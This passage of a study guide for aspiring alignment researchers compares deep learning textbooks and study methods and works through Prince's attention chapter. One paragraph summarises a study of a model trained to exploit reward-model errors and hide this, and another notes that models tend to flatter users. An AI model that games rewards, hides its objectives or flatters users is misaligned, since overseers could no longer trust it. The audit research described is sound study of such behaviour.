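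The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise the network could halve the code and double the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The features also need checking. In the example, the language model might use two separate features that often occur together, and the single diagonal feature would then be a more compact but misleading description.

Evidence from 2025 on the usefulness of sparse autoencoder features is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tests them in *probes*, small classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations. It compares probes trained on these features with ordinary probes across 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The features helped on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods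 brought no consistent improvement. A team at Google DeepMind found that a simple probe on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on the features did, especially on prompts unlike its training data, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), is more encouraging. The researchers trained a model to exploit the known errors of reward models and to hide this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. They could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

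The results are compatible if sparse autoencoders are better for exploration than for detection. Researchers who know what to look for can label examples and train a probe, while those who don't can at least read through a list of the autoencoder's features. Alignment researchers face both situations, so sparse autoencoders are worth learning and worth comparing with a simple probe in every experiment.

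### Current texts for the gaps

Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF is the natural next step after Prince's section 19.5. The Manning edition covers supervised fine-tuning in chapter 4, reward models in chapter 5 and reinforcement learning in chapter 6, and also discusses DPO and verifiable rewards. Earlier online drafts number the chapters differently, so it is safer to look topics up by title. The RBC Borealis tutorial is much shorter and uses nearly the same notation as Prince, so it is the easiest place to see the KL-penalized objective and DPO derived in full.

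Readers who want more reinforcement learning can use Kevin Murphy's free *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, which also covers language models and has been revised several times since 2024. It is dense, and better for looking up a method than for learning it the first time. Jurafsky and Martin's free draft of *Speech and Language Processing* is gentler. The first of its three current volumes is a self-contained introduction to language models for readers who know basic probability, linear algebra and Python. Someone who finds Lambert too abrupt would do better to start with that volume.

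François Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning* (2023) is free and short enough to read on a phone. Version 1.3, from May 2026, adds a section on large-scale training, and earlier updates added a chapter on low-compute methods such as LoRA and two paragraphs on RLHF. It works well as a quick survey but is too brief to teach any of these topics on its own. Fleuret warns that the $40 copies on Amazon are unauthorized.

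The third edition of Chollet and Watson's *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), which is free to read online, teaches through code and avoids mathematical notation. According to Manning's summary, chapter 16 covers fine-tuning a billion-parameter Gemma model with LoRA, then gives an overview of RLHF and reasoning methods. The book suits people who want to run code before they study the theory. It uses the Keras library, while most alignment code uses PyTorch directly, so readers will probably have to relearn some things.

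The papers above are still the best sources on scaling laws and sparse autoencoders. ARENA, a free programming course for people entering alignment research, has PyTorch exercises on sparse autoencoders and RLHF.

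## Reading cover to cover or consulting

The three textbooks total nearly 2,000 pages, and learners also need time for the post-training and interpretability material that the books leave out. A learner can read one of the books from start to finish or open it only when a question comes up.

### What the authors expect of readers

Prince explains in section 1.7 that most of his chapters have a main text, notes and problems, and that he wrote the main text to be read on its own. He recommends trying the problems at the points marked in the margins, because some of them help readers understand the text.

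An unusual amount of what alignment researchers need from Prince's book is in the chapter notes rather than the main text. The notes cover AdamW and warm-up (chapter 6), the ways data can change after training (chapter 8), and RLHF (chapter 19). A reader who skips the notes will probably miss more that matters for alignment than one who skips the chapters on GANs and flows.

Bishop and Bishop describe their book as linear, meaning each chapter depends only on earlier ones. This suits people who read in order, but a reader can also start at a later chapter and work backwards. The chapter on transformers, for example, uses layer normalization from chapter 7 and residual connections from chapter 9, but very little from the chapter on convolutional networks. A reader working backwards has to guess which earlier chapters matter, though.

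Goodfellow and colleagues are the most willing to let readers skip material. Readers who know linear algebra, probability and basic machine learning can skip the whole first part, and those who only want to build a working system can stop after the second. In chapter 3, readers who know probability need only section 3.14, and in chapter 5, those who know machine learning can go straight to section 5.11. Goodfellow and colleagues refer novices who want a broader treatment to other textbooks, including Bishop's from 2006. Their advice about stopping after the second part is out of date, because sparse autoencoders are covered in the third part, in chapter 14.

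### Minimal basics, then research

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, strongly favors consulting textbooks over reading them cover to cover. In advice he last revised in September 2025, he tells newcomers to mechanistic interpretability to spend no more than a month learning the bare minimum before starting research. He then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of one or two weeks, with most projects dropped at the end of a sprint.

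During the month, learners should become fluent in linear algebra, code a transformer from scratch, get used to a software library for interpretability experiments, and learn to code four techniques on a small model such as GPT-2. One of these is *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them change the output. Nanda recommends videos for the linear algebra and ARENA's exercises for most of the coding, and he assigns no chapters from the three textbooks.

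He mainly argues that a project gives learning a direction, because people notice what they don't know when an experiment requires it and then have a reason to learn it. He considers it fine to interrupt a project for half a day to pick up some background. Prince's chapters average 21 pages, so at six pages an hour, half a day is about enough for one chapter.

Nanda also sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Writing and debugging an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours, while it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good. He wants beginners to start with the skills that give fast feedback. By the same argument, someone who reads a textbook without trying the problems gets no feedback.

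He tells newcomers to skim most papers but to study at least one in full, writing a summary and working out why the paper exists. The same approach works for textbooks. A learner can study two or three chapters closely and treat the rest as a reference.

The one-month limit may not suit every self-learner. Nanda assumes that people already know basic Python and introductory machine learning, so a complete beginner may need to read several textbook chapters before the month starts. He is also writing about one field, which he thinks is unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need little computing power. He reports that newcomers he supervises often publish at a top conference within a few months. But they went through an application process and meet weekly with an experienced researcher, while a self-learner usually has nobody to point out misunderstandings.

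One reader who already knew the mathematics set out to follow his plan and added a single textbook chapter, Prince's chapter 12 on transformers. The reader listed *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* next, but noted that it was too complicated for now. Chapter 12 does little to prepare someone for that paper because it doesn't cover pre-norm or the separate contributions of attention heads. Section 12.1.6 in Bishop and Bishop and the chapter on attention in *Dive into Deep Learning* would help such a reader more than further chapters of Prince.

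Learners can also consult a language model instead of a book. Nanda encourages this and suggests giving the model the relevant paper or source code first, but he tells people not to let it write their practice code. A textbook chapter is still better at covering points a learner would not have thought to ask about. A learner can use both, since a model given Prince's chapter can answer in Prince's notation.

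### What other guides assign

Most guides to entering the field give similar advice. In an earlier guide, *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith argue that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". They suggest textbooks only for linear algebra and Python. For neural networks they recommend one video by Andrej Karpathy, and they describe the popular fast.ai course as good but more work than necessary. They are much more demanding about transformers, saying that learners should understand every part and fill in a template of GPT-2 until it passes the accompanying tests.

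Gabriel Mukobi's longer guide, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022), has seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk to original experiments. For general deep learning, he tells readers to choose one of seven resources, listed roughly from best to worst. The first six are courses and tutorials, and the last is a free online book by Michael Nielsen, which is not one of the three textbooks. In newer advice from July 2024, Mukobi recommends about six and a half hours of videos and articles on backpropagation, transformers and language models. He adds that people traditionally take a couple of deep learning classes.

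Jacob Hilton built his deep learning curriculum around papers and exercises, focusing on aligning language models. It is for people who already know the basics, and he expects most of them to find it hard, especially without a mentor. A record on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, suggests that he started it in about mid-2022 and last changed it around the end of 2023, though the record is old.

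Training programmes rely mainly on code. ARENA planned to send participants a notebook of reading and exercises before its January 2026 programme, covering PyTorch, linear algebra and einops (a library for rearranging arrays of numbers). The first of the programme's five weeks was an optional review of neural networks. ARENA scheduled its ninth programme for 5 October to 6 November 2026, and the call for applicants includes the same optional week. The ML4Good camp's *Camp Pre-work (required for everyone)* also consists largely of PyTorch notebooks and tutorials.

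Reading groups can ask for less. In *Week 0*, MIT AI Alignment tells members that one playlist of videos by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown is enough, because the group aims for conceptual understanding rather than practical skill. The *Alignment 201 curriculum* is for people who have taken courses on both deep learning and reinforcement learning. Even so, it advises most people who plan to work on alignment to get much more experience from their own projects before reading it in full.

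| Advice | Date | Materials for deep learning | Later than Prince and Bishop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and Smith | 2022 | One video, then coding | No |
| Mukobi's levelling guide | 2022 | A course, or Nielsen's book | No |
| *Alignment 201 curriculum* | 2022 | Assumes a course | No |
| Hilton's curriculum | 2022 to about 2023 | Papers and exercises | Mostly no |
| Mukobi's newer advice | July 2024 | Videos and articles, perhaps courses | Yes |
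| Nanda's advice | September 2025 | Videos and coding exercises | Yes |
| ARENA | 2026 | Notebooks | Yes |

Prince's and Bishop's books came out at the end of 2023, so their absence from the 2022 guides is no evidence against them. Mukobi's omission of Goodfellow's book from a list of seven options means more, because that book had been out for six years by 2022. Mukobi probably left it out because it has no exercises and doesn't cover transformers.

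The later guides could have included the newer books, but people tend to recommend what they have used or made themselves. Nanda admits that many of his links are to his own work because he knows it best. The guides are good evidence that people can enter the field without a textbook, but not that a course or videos teach the same material better than Prince's book does.

Hiring criteria also favour practice. Mukobi asked researchers and engineers at seven organizations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research. All said that being able to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate. Nanda reports that weak engineering skills are among the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising people. Theory matters more for people who lead research than for those who mainly write and run experiments.

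### The case for reading straight through

Consulting a book fills only the gaps a learner notices. For example, one recent student worked through ARENA's material to prepare for alignment research. The student had most of the prerequisites for modern machine learning but had largely neglected transformers and reinforcement learning at university. They had also seen the cross-entropy loss many times without learning where its formula came from.

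The same student later made a mistake while building GPT-2 from scratch. In the pre-norm design, the attention step should be

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

The student's code normalized the running total first and then added to that:

x ← Norm(x)

x ← x + Attention(x)

Suppose x is (3, 1). Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so Norm(x) is (1, −1). If attention then outputs (0.5, 0.5), the correct result is (3.5, 1.5), but the student's code gives (1.5, −0.5). The code would give the same result for (5, 1), which also normalizes to (1, −1), so the bug erases a difference that the residual stream should have kept. The program still runs and the model still trains, only less well, so nothing prompts the student to look anything up.

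Someone who had studied chapter 12 of Bishop and Bishop would have a good chance of spotting this, because the chapter gives the correct equations. Reading a whole book only protects a learner from gaps in what that book covers. Reading all of Prince would have helped less than that one chapter, because the older design he presents could even make the mistake look normal.

Exercises can also leave gaps. In a blog post about Hilton's first exercise, *Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus*, a learner reports that switching between the two correct placements of layer normalization made no difference to performance. The model was small, and in very deep transformers the placement can affect whether training is stable.

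Consulting a textbook only as needed probably works least well for mathematics, because each idea depends on several others. Someone who looks up the ELBO without knowing KL divergence, for instance, has to look up KL divergence, then expectations, and may lose track of the original question. Reading Bishop and Bishop in order avoids this. A software engineer using Mukobi's guide commented that the mathematics and machine learning prerequisites take more than a few YouTube videos.

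Some alignment research is mostly mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy works on the *learning-theoretic agenda*, which tries to give alignment a rigorous basis using theories of learning and computation. Her reading list for newcomers has about twenty books on subjects such as computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and bandit algorithms (methods for choosing between options with uncertain rewards). None of them is a deep learning textbook. A student who wants to work on this agenda could finish all three books compared here and still lack most of the preparation they need.

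Kosoy's list also shows that serious theoretical study can be selective. She names the most important chapters in most of the books, such as chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's *Probability*, and says that she has not read everything on the list from cover to cover. A theorist needs to read the chosen chapters in order and in full, including the proofs, but does not need to finish every book.

Some people read these books cover to cover. Adrian Rosebrock, who teaches computer vision online, says he has read Goodfellow's twice, and Chao Ma published notes on its chapters during 2025 and 2026. These examples show that it can be done, but not how common it is, because people who give up partway rarely write about it. The examples also don't show what Rosebrock or Ma would have learned by spending the same hours on code.

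A course timetable makes systematic reading easier to keep up. *Syllabus · UDL mapping* assigns the matching chapters of Prince before each lecture. It spends two class sessions on regularization, a sign that some chapters need more time than others. A self-learner can follow the timetable without taking the course.

### What training programmes have measured

No programme seems to have published figures on which books its participants used or how much of them they finished. The available reports focus on careers. For its May and June 2026 programme, ARENA counted eight participants who were applying for alignment jobs, five more who planned to, and others who already had work lined up. Such results can't be used to separate the effect of participants' earlier reading from that of five weeks of full-time teaching.

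Figures on reading from such a programme would also be hard to apply to people studying alone. ARENA accepts about 30 people at a time, requires some skill in mathematics and coding, and gives them partners and teaching assistants. It has published its material for everyone else and suggests they work at their own pace and in whatever way suits them. A better test would follow self-learners with similar starting skills, have half of them read a textbook first and half start with code, and give everyone the same research task a few months later.

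Until someone does that, the individual reports above are anecdotes and the guides are informed opinion. Experiments on general study methods compare ways of studying a given text, so they don't settle how much of a textbook to read.

### Pages and hours

Page counts at least indicate how long each plan would take. The table assumes three pages an hour, which leaves time to rework the equations and try a few problems in each chapter. The counts include Prince's notes and both books' exercises, but not the appendices. The last column compares each plan with Nanda's month, which is a full working month of about 200 hours.

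| Route | Pages | Hours | Share of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince, all 21 chapters | 435 | 145 | 73% |
| Prince, chapters 2 to 9, 11, 12, 19 and 20 | 245 | 82 | 41% |
| Bishop and Bishop, all 20 chapters | 608 | 203 | 101% |
| Bishop and Bishop, chapters 6 to 9 and 12 | 166 | 55 | 28% |

These estimates depend heavily on the reading pace, which is a guess. At six pages an hour, which may suit someone who already knows the mathematics and skips the problems, every estimate halves. At two pages an hour, all of Prince's book takes 218 hours.

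The shorter Prince route leaves out the chapters on images, graphs and generative models. Adding the 13 pages on the ELBO and sampling, plus the six on value alignment, brings it to 264 pages, or 88 hours.

For people who already know probability, the shorter Bishop route looks much quicker than Prince's. Anyone else also needs chapters 2 and 3, which add 88 pages and bring the total to 254 pages and 85 hours, about the same as Prince's.

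Mukobi allows far more time than Nanda. He estimates 100 to 200 hours for each of his seven levels, split about equally between reading and building. His levels on deep learning and transformers together would include 100 to 200 hours of reading or watching, enough to read all of Prince at all but the slowest pace in that range. These estimates are rough. A reader questioned the guide's original target of reimplementing a paper in 10 to 20 hours and mentioned one project that had taken 220. Mukobi replied that the target was mostly a made-up number.

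Most self-learners also have jobs or courses. At ten hours a week, Nanda's month of study takes 20 weeks, and the shorter Prince route takes about eight.

### Three learners

The first case is a *programmer* who writes Python every day, remembers some calculus and wants to work on interpretability or fine-tuning. Prince's chapters 2 to 7 and 12 cover loss functions, optimization, backpropagation and transformers. They come to about 134 pages, or 45 hours of reading, which leaves 155 hours of the month for code. Building a small transformer took the Shakespeare blogger about 20 hours, so the programmer has time for that and several of ARENA's sections.

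The programmer can leave the rest of Prince until a project requires it. Sections 19.1 and 19.5 are useful before a first experiment with reinforcement learning, and chapters 8 and 20 help when a model does well in training but badly elsewhere. Trying one of a chapter's problems is a quick way to decide whether to read it. Someone who can derive the gradient for a layer's weights without help probably doesn't need chapter 7.

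Bishop and Bishop's chapters 6 to 9 and 12 suit a *mathematician* with little programming experience well, and may take only 28 hours at six pages an hour. But Nanda's month assumes basic Python, and Mukobi allows 100 to 200 hours for learning software engineering. For a mathematician who has never programmed, that could take as long as the whole month, so it's more realistic to start counting the month after learning Python.

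The mathematician is also the one most likely to read all 608 pages, because the book gets more enjoyable as the mathematics gets harder. Reading it all would take up the month and leave no time to build a transformer. Working through Prince's notebooks for chapters 6, 7 and 12, each straight after the matching chapter in Bishop and Bishop, keeps the coding from being left to the end.

Finally, a *theory-minded student* might want to explain why networks generalize, or prove something about what training can and cannot guarantee. Nanda's limit doesn't really apply here, because he designed it for an experimental field with quick feedback, and working through definitions and proofs is already part of a theorist's job. Reading all of Bishop and Bishop would take about 20 weeks at ten hours a week, which fits easily into the two semesters Springer suggests.

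Even this student can save time by choosing a research agenda first. For Kosoy's agenda, the learning theory textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is a better use of the hours, and she recommends its first part and chapter 21. For the theory of deep networks, a good start is chapters 2 to 9 of Bishop and Bishop and chapter 20 of Prince, which total 283 pages, or 94 hours. Neither book contains many proofs about generalization, so the student will soon need research papers. Coding the 40-point example of double descent takes an afternoon and gives a theorist a concrete case to check a proof against.

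## Studying a chapter so that it can be used

A learner can spend 45 hours on the main chapters of Prince and a month later be unable to use most of them. Psychologists have long compared ways of studying a text, and newer trials have tested the effect of help from an AI model. None of the experiments described here used a deep learning textbook, but they give good reasons to spend less time rereading and more time recalling, deriving and coding.

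### Recall against rereading

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two passages of under 280 words each, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes apiece. The students then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down what they remembered of the other, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled slightly more of the passage they had reread (81% against 75%). Students tested after a week recalled 56% of the passage they had written down from memory and 42% of the one they had reread, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

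In a second experiment, 180 students spent each of the session's four periods either reading a passage or recalling it. The last column gives the students' ratings of how well they would remember it after a week.

| Session | Times read | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
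| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Extra time may explain some of this gap, since each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period only five, but the times were equal in the first experiment. The confidence ratings may matter most to self-learners. The students who had only read expected to remember the most and remembered the least, and someone studying alone has no exam to reveal the same mistake.

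*Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues, 2013) reviews ten techniques that students can use without supervision. Only self-testing and spreading study over time got the highest rating. Asking why a stated fact is true, explaining steps to oneself and mixing different kinds of problem got a moderate rating. Rereading, highlighting and summarizing got a low rating.

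*A Meta-Analysis of Ten Learning Techniques* later combined 242 studies of the same ten techniques. The same two were the most effective, and even underlining had some benefit. But most of the studies measured memory for facts, which is very different from deriving a gradient, and self-testing may help less with complicated material.

### Exercises against reading

In *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport*, Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2015) studied a setting closer to self-study, a free online psychology course with videos, an online text and interactive exercises. Of the 27,720 people who registered, only 1,154 took the final exam, and 939 of those had signed up for the text and exercises.

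In their statistical model, doing one standard deviation more exercises raised quiz scores by 0.44 standard deviations. The same increase in reading or in watching videos raised them by only about 0.065. Students spent less time on the exercises than on reading (21.6 hours against 25.0), so the exercises' larger effect was not simply a result of taking longer.

These numbers make reading look less useful than it probably was. The quizzes drew their questions from the same project that produced the exercises, which favoured people who had done them. The model also estimates that people who read more go on to do more exercises, with a coefficient of 0.39. Including that route gives reading a total effect of

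0.065 + 0.39 × 0.44 ≈ 0.24

which is more than half the figure for exercises. On the final exam, which the lecturer wrote separately, students who did many exercises but little reading or watching averaged 26.7 out of 40. Those who also read a lot averaged 28.2, and those who did little of anything averaged about 23.

The larger problem is that nobody assigned students to do more or fewer exercises. Keen students probably do more of them and would score well anyway. Reich (2015) made this objection to much of the early research on online courses, noting that it doesn't take much data to show that effort correlates with achievement. Koedinger and colleagues used software that searches for causal relationships, but it can't fully correct for differences in motivation that nobody measured.

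Replications have the same weakness, though they cover very different learners. *The Doer Effect at Scale* reports the pattern among 18,546 students in seven courses, but its publisher sells course software with built-in exercises. *Does the Doer Effect Exist Beyond WEIRD Populations?* (Butler, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) covers 234 learners in Uganda who listened to lectures on the radio and answered practice questions by phone. Butler, Borchers and colleagues work at the same university as Koedinger but had no part in designing the course. Learners who did one standard deviation more practice scored, on average, 0.38 standard deviations higher on the exam.

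The psychology course also gives some idea of how much people read when nobody makes them. Of the 9,075 people who signed up for the online text, about 15% never opened a page. The rest opened 33 different pages on average, and the most thorough reader opened 192. They probably read fewer pages than they opened. A self-learner who plans to read 435 pages of Prince will probably find the plan harder to keep than it looks.

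### What changes for an adult studying alone

In the recall experiments, a researcher chose the passage, set the timer and scored the answers. A self-learner has to do all three, and scoring is the hardest to do honestly. The results on exercises come from people who finished a course with deadlines or a certificate, so they can't show whether exercises would have kept those who dropped out from giving up.

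Prior education may also affect how much practice helps. In Butler and colleagues' study in Uganda, the least educated learners appeared to benefit most, but there were too few people at each level to be sure. Someone with a physics degree may gain little from easy questions on material they partly know, and may do better starting with harder ones.

Readers can look up most facts, so it matters which ones they practice recalling. There is no point in memorizing that GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, but it is much more useful to know without looking which dimension of an array holds the tokens, because a programmer who doesn't know will not notice when the code uses the wrong one.

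### When AI help teaches and when it replaces learning

Trials of AI models as study aids have had very mixed results. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with well-run physics classes at Harvard, where students worked on problems together. The 194 students took one lesson in each format and learned about twice as much with the tutor, in slightly less time. The researchers had given the tutor complete worked solutions and told it to take students through one step at a time. They tested the students straight after each lesson, so the trial does not show how much the students remembered later.

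*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Another version of the chatbot had access to the solutions and common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did even better on the practice problems, and they scored about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

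Google tested Learn Your Way, a system that rewrites a textbook chapter for the reader's level and interests and adds quizzes, slides, audio lessons and diagrams. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 students aged 15 to 18 the system and another 30 the original chapter as a PDF. The Learn Your Way group scored 77% on a test straight afterwards, against 68% for the PDF group. Three to seven days later, the scores were 78% and 67%.

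The evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-values of about 0.03 come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.06. The Learn Your Way group also studied for nearly nine minutes longer on average, and all of them took quizzes, which the PDF did not have. Students who also tried the slides, audio or diagrams did not score significantly higher than those who used only the text and quizzes. Google's technical report on the system, *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), says that the trial cannot show which component helped. The quizzes seem the most likely, given the experiments on recall, and a reader of Prince can get much the same benefit from the problems at the end of each chapter.

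*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from Anthropic, reports the trial most relevant to alignment work. The researchers asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, which none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. These programmers were not significantly faster, and on a later quiz without AI they scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant had met more errors and fixed them alone. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so experience does not reliably prevent this loss of learning.

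Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
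| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. They chose their own patterns, so the more careful people might have learned more anyway, and the highest score comes from just two people. The bottom row is still a useful warning, because people who kept pasting in errors were the slowest and learned the least, although they probably felt they were doing the work themselves.

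An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such harm. Beginners who had a code generator did better during training than those who didn't, and at least as well a week later, when neither group had one. But after generating code, they had to modify code by hand, which may have made them understand it.

Whether the student or the AI did the difficult part explains much of the disagreement between these trials. The Harvard tutor made students work through each step, and the Turkish chatbot that gave only hints at least left the solving to them. The ordinary chatbot and the Trio assistant would do the whole task on request, and the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. The trials also made different comparisons. Learn Your Way was compared only with a PDF without questions, while the Trio assistant was compared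 with doing two hands-on programming tasks without it, which is already a good way to learn.

Newer work is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that performance improves with AI but is flat or lower once the AI is removed, and that results vary widely with the design of the interaction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of major contests. The best programmers may use AI to practise more and others to practise less, but the data are observational.

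The Trio assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026 but could already write correct code for both tasks, so its age hardly weakens the result. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require even less thought from the user.

### Six steps through Prince's section on attention

The procedure below combines these findings. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have better evidence than others. The example is sections 12.2 and 12.3 of Prince's book, which build up self-attention. The example uses six tokens, vectors of length 8 and two heads, the sizes in Prince's notebook on multi-head attention.

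**1. Before reading, the learner spends ten minutes on Problem 12.1.** The problem is to work out how many parameters self-attention needs to compute the queries, keys and values, how many attention weights there are, and how many parameters a fully connected layer would need to link all the inputs to all the outputs. The learner can do only the last part without the chapter. There are 6 × 8 = 48 inputs and as many outputs, so the layer needs 48² weights and 48 biases, or 2,352 parameters. The other answers will be guesses, which is fine, because *Students Can (Mostly) Recognize Effective Learning* cites experiments in which trying questions first improved later learning even when people were almost certain to get them wrong. A learner who can't do the fully connected part should study Prince's earlier chapters on plain networks before chapter 12.

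**2. Read the main text.** The learner reads with a pencil and writes down the size of each new matrix before checking it:

| Quantity | Size in Prince's notation |
|---|---|
| Input X | 8 × 6 |
| Query weights for one head | 4 × 8 |
| Queries Q for one head | 4 × 6 |
| Scores KᵀQ | 6 × 6 |
| Output of one head | 4 × 6 |
| Both heads joined | 8 × 6 |

A learner can fail at this step without noticing, because every sentence seems familiar even when they cannot predict the size of the next matrix. It helps to ask why each matrix has the size it does. The scores, for instance, form a 6 × 6 matrix because each entry compares one token with another. The learner can then return to Problem 12.1 and calculate that there are 3 × (8² + 8) = 216 parameters and, for a single head, 36 attention weights.

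**3. Close the book and rederive.** The learner writes out self-attention on a blank page, then proves that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs, which is another of the chapter's problems. Let P be a matrix that reorders the columns of X. Leaving out the biases, XP gives queries QP, keys KP and values VP. The scores become

(KP)ᵀ(QP) = Pᵀ(KᵀQ)P

The softmax treats each column separately, so the attention weights A become PᵀAP. The output is then

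VP · PᵀAP = VAP

because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. This is the old output with its columns reordered.

Learners who have memorized the symbols instead of the calculation often write softmax(QKᵀ)V, which is the formula for tokens stored as rows. Prince stores tokens as columns, so QKᵀ is a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries don't correspond to pairs of tokens.

**4. Code the result.** The learner writes the same function in an empty file, without a model's help, and tests it on the three-token example from the section on attention. Without a mask, the output for token 3 should be (1.432, 0.860). If the code applies the softmax along rows instead of columns, it runs without an error but returns (1.95, 1.08). Checking that each column of attention weights sums to one would catch this mistake. Running the proof as a test, by reordering the tokens, would catch some bugs but not this one, because the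 outputs of a softmax along rows reorder in the same way.

**5. Checking against the notebook.** Prince's notebook on multi-head attention prints the correct output for its own random inputs and weights, so the learner can paste the function in and compare. For the starred problems, the learner can compare with the answers on Prince's website. If the numbers differ, the learner should find the first line where the two calculations differ, rather than repeatedly giving the error to a model, which was the pattern that did worst in the Trio trial. Learners usually fail at this step by reading a solution and thinking it was obvious. Anyone who notices themselves doing this should close the solution and write it out again.

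**6. Returning after a delay.** According to Scientific American Mind (2013), an analysis of 254 studies found that people recalled 47% of the material after spaced study and 37% after studying it in one block. No experiment gives the best interval for a textbook chapter, but two days, a week and a month are reasonable choices. Using new numbers each time keeps the learner from reusing remembered answers. For example, with ten tokens, vectors of length 12 and three attention heads, each head's query matrix is 4 × 10 and its score matrix is 10 × 10.

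Problem 12.7, on the extra computation a masked attention layer needs when a token is added, is useful for reviewing the chapter later. Adding a seventh token requires, among other things, seven dot products in each head. A learner who starts recomputing all seven outputs remembers the formula but has forgotten what the mask does.

Returning to each of Prince's chapters 2 to 7 and 12 three times, for half an hour each time, takes 10.5 hours on top of about 45 hours of reading. The extra time is reasonable for chapters a learner expects to use every week, but would be wasted on a chapter about GANs that someone reads only for background.

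### Asking a model to criticize an explanation

Prince's problems test calculation better than they test understanding expressed in words. Nanda advises newcomers to explain a technique in writing to a language model, with a good review paper in the model's context, and to ask for corrections until there are none left. Because models tend to praise their users' work, Nanda suggests presenting the explanation as another person's claim, saying that it seems wrong, and asking for help giving that person direct but constructive feedback.

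Telling a model that an explanation seems wrong removes one bias but may introduce another, by leading the model to find faults in a correct explanation. The learner can test for this by using the same prompt with two explanations of attention, one correct and one with a deliberate error, such as a softmax along the wrong axis. If the model objects equally strongly to both, its criticism is of little use, and a neutral request to list any errors or confirm that there are none may work better.

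The reference text can also mislead the model. With Prince's chapter 12 in its context, the model might repeat his mistaken claim that layer normalization uses statistics across tokens, and tell a learner who had it right that they are wrong. A few lines of code settle this question faster than discussion. The learner can change one token's vector before the normalization and check whether the other tokens' results change.

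Another drawback of repeated correction is that after five rounds, the explanation may be excellent but mostly the model's work. Handing work over in this way is also what hurt the programmers learning Trio. The learner can check by closing the chat, waiting a day and writing the explanation again from memory. If the old mistakes come back, the model's corrections improved the text but not the learner's understanding.
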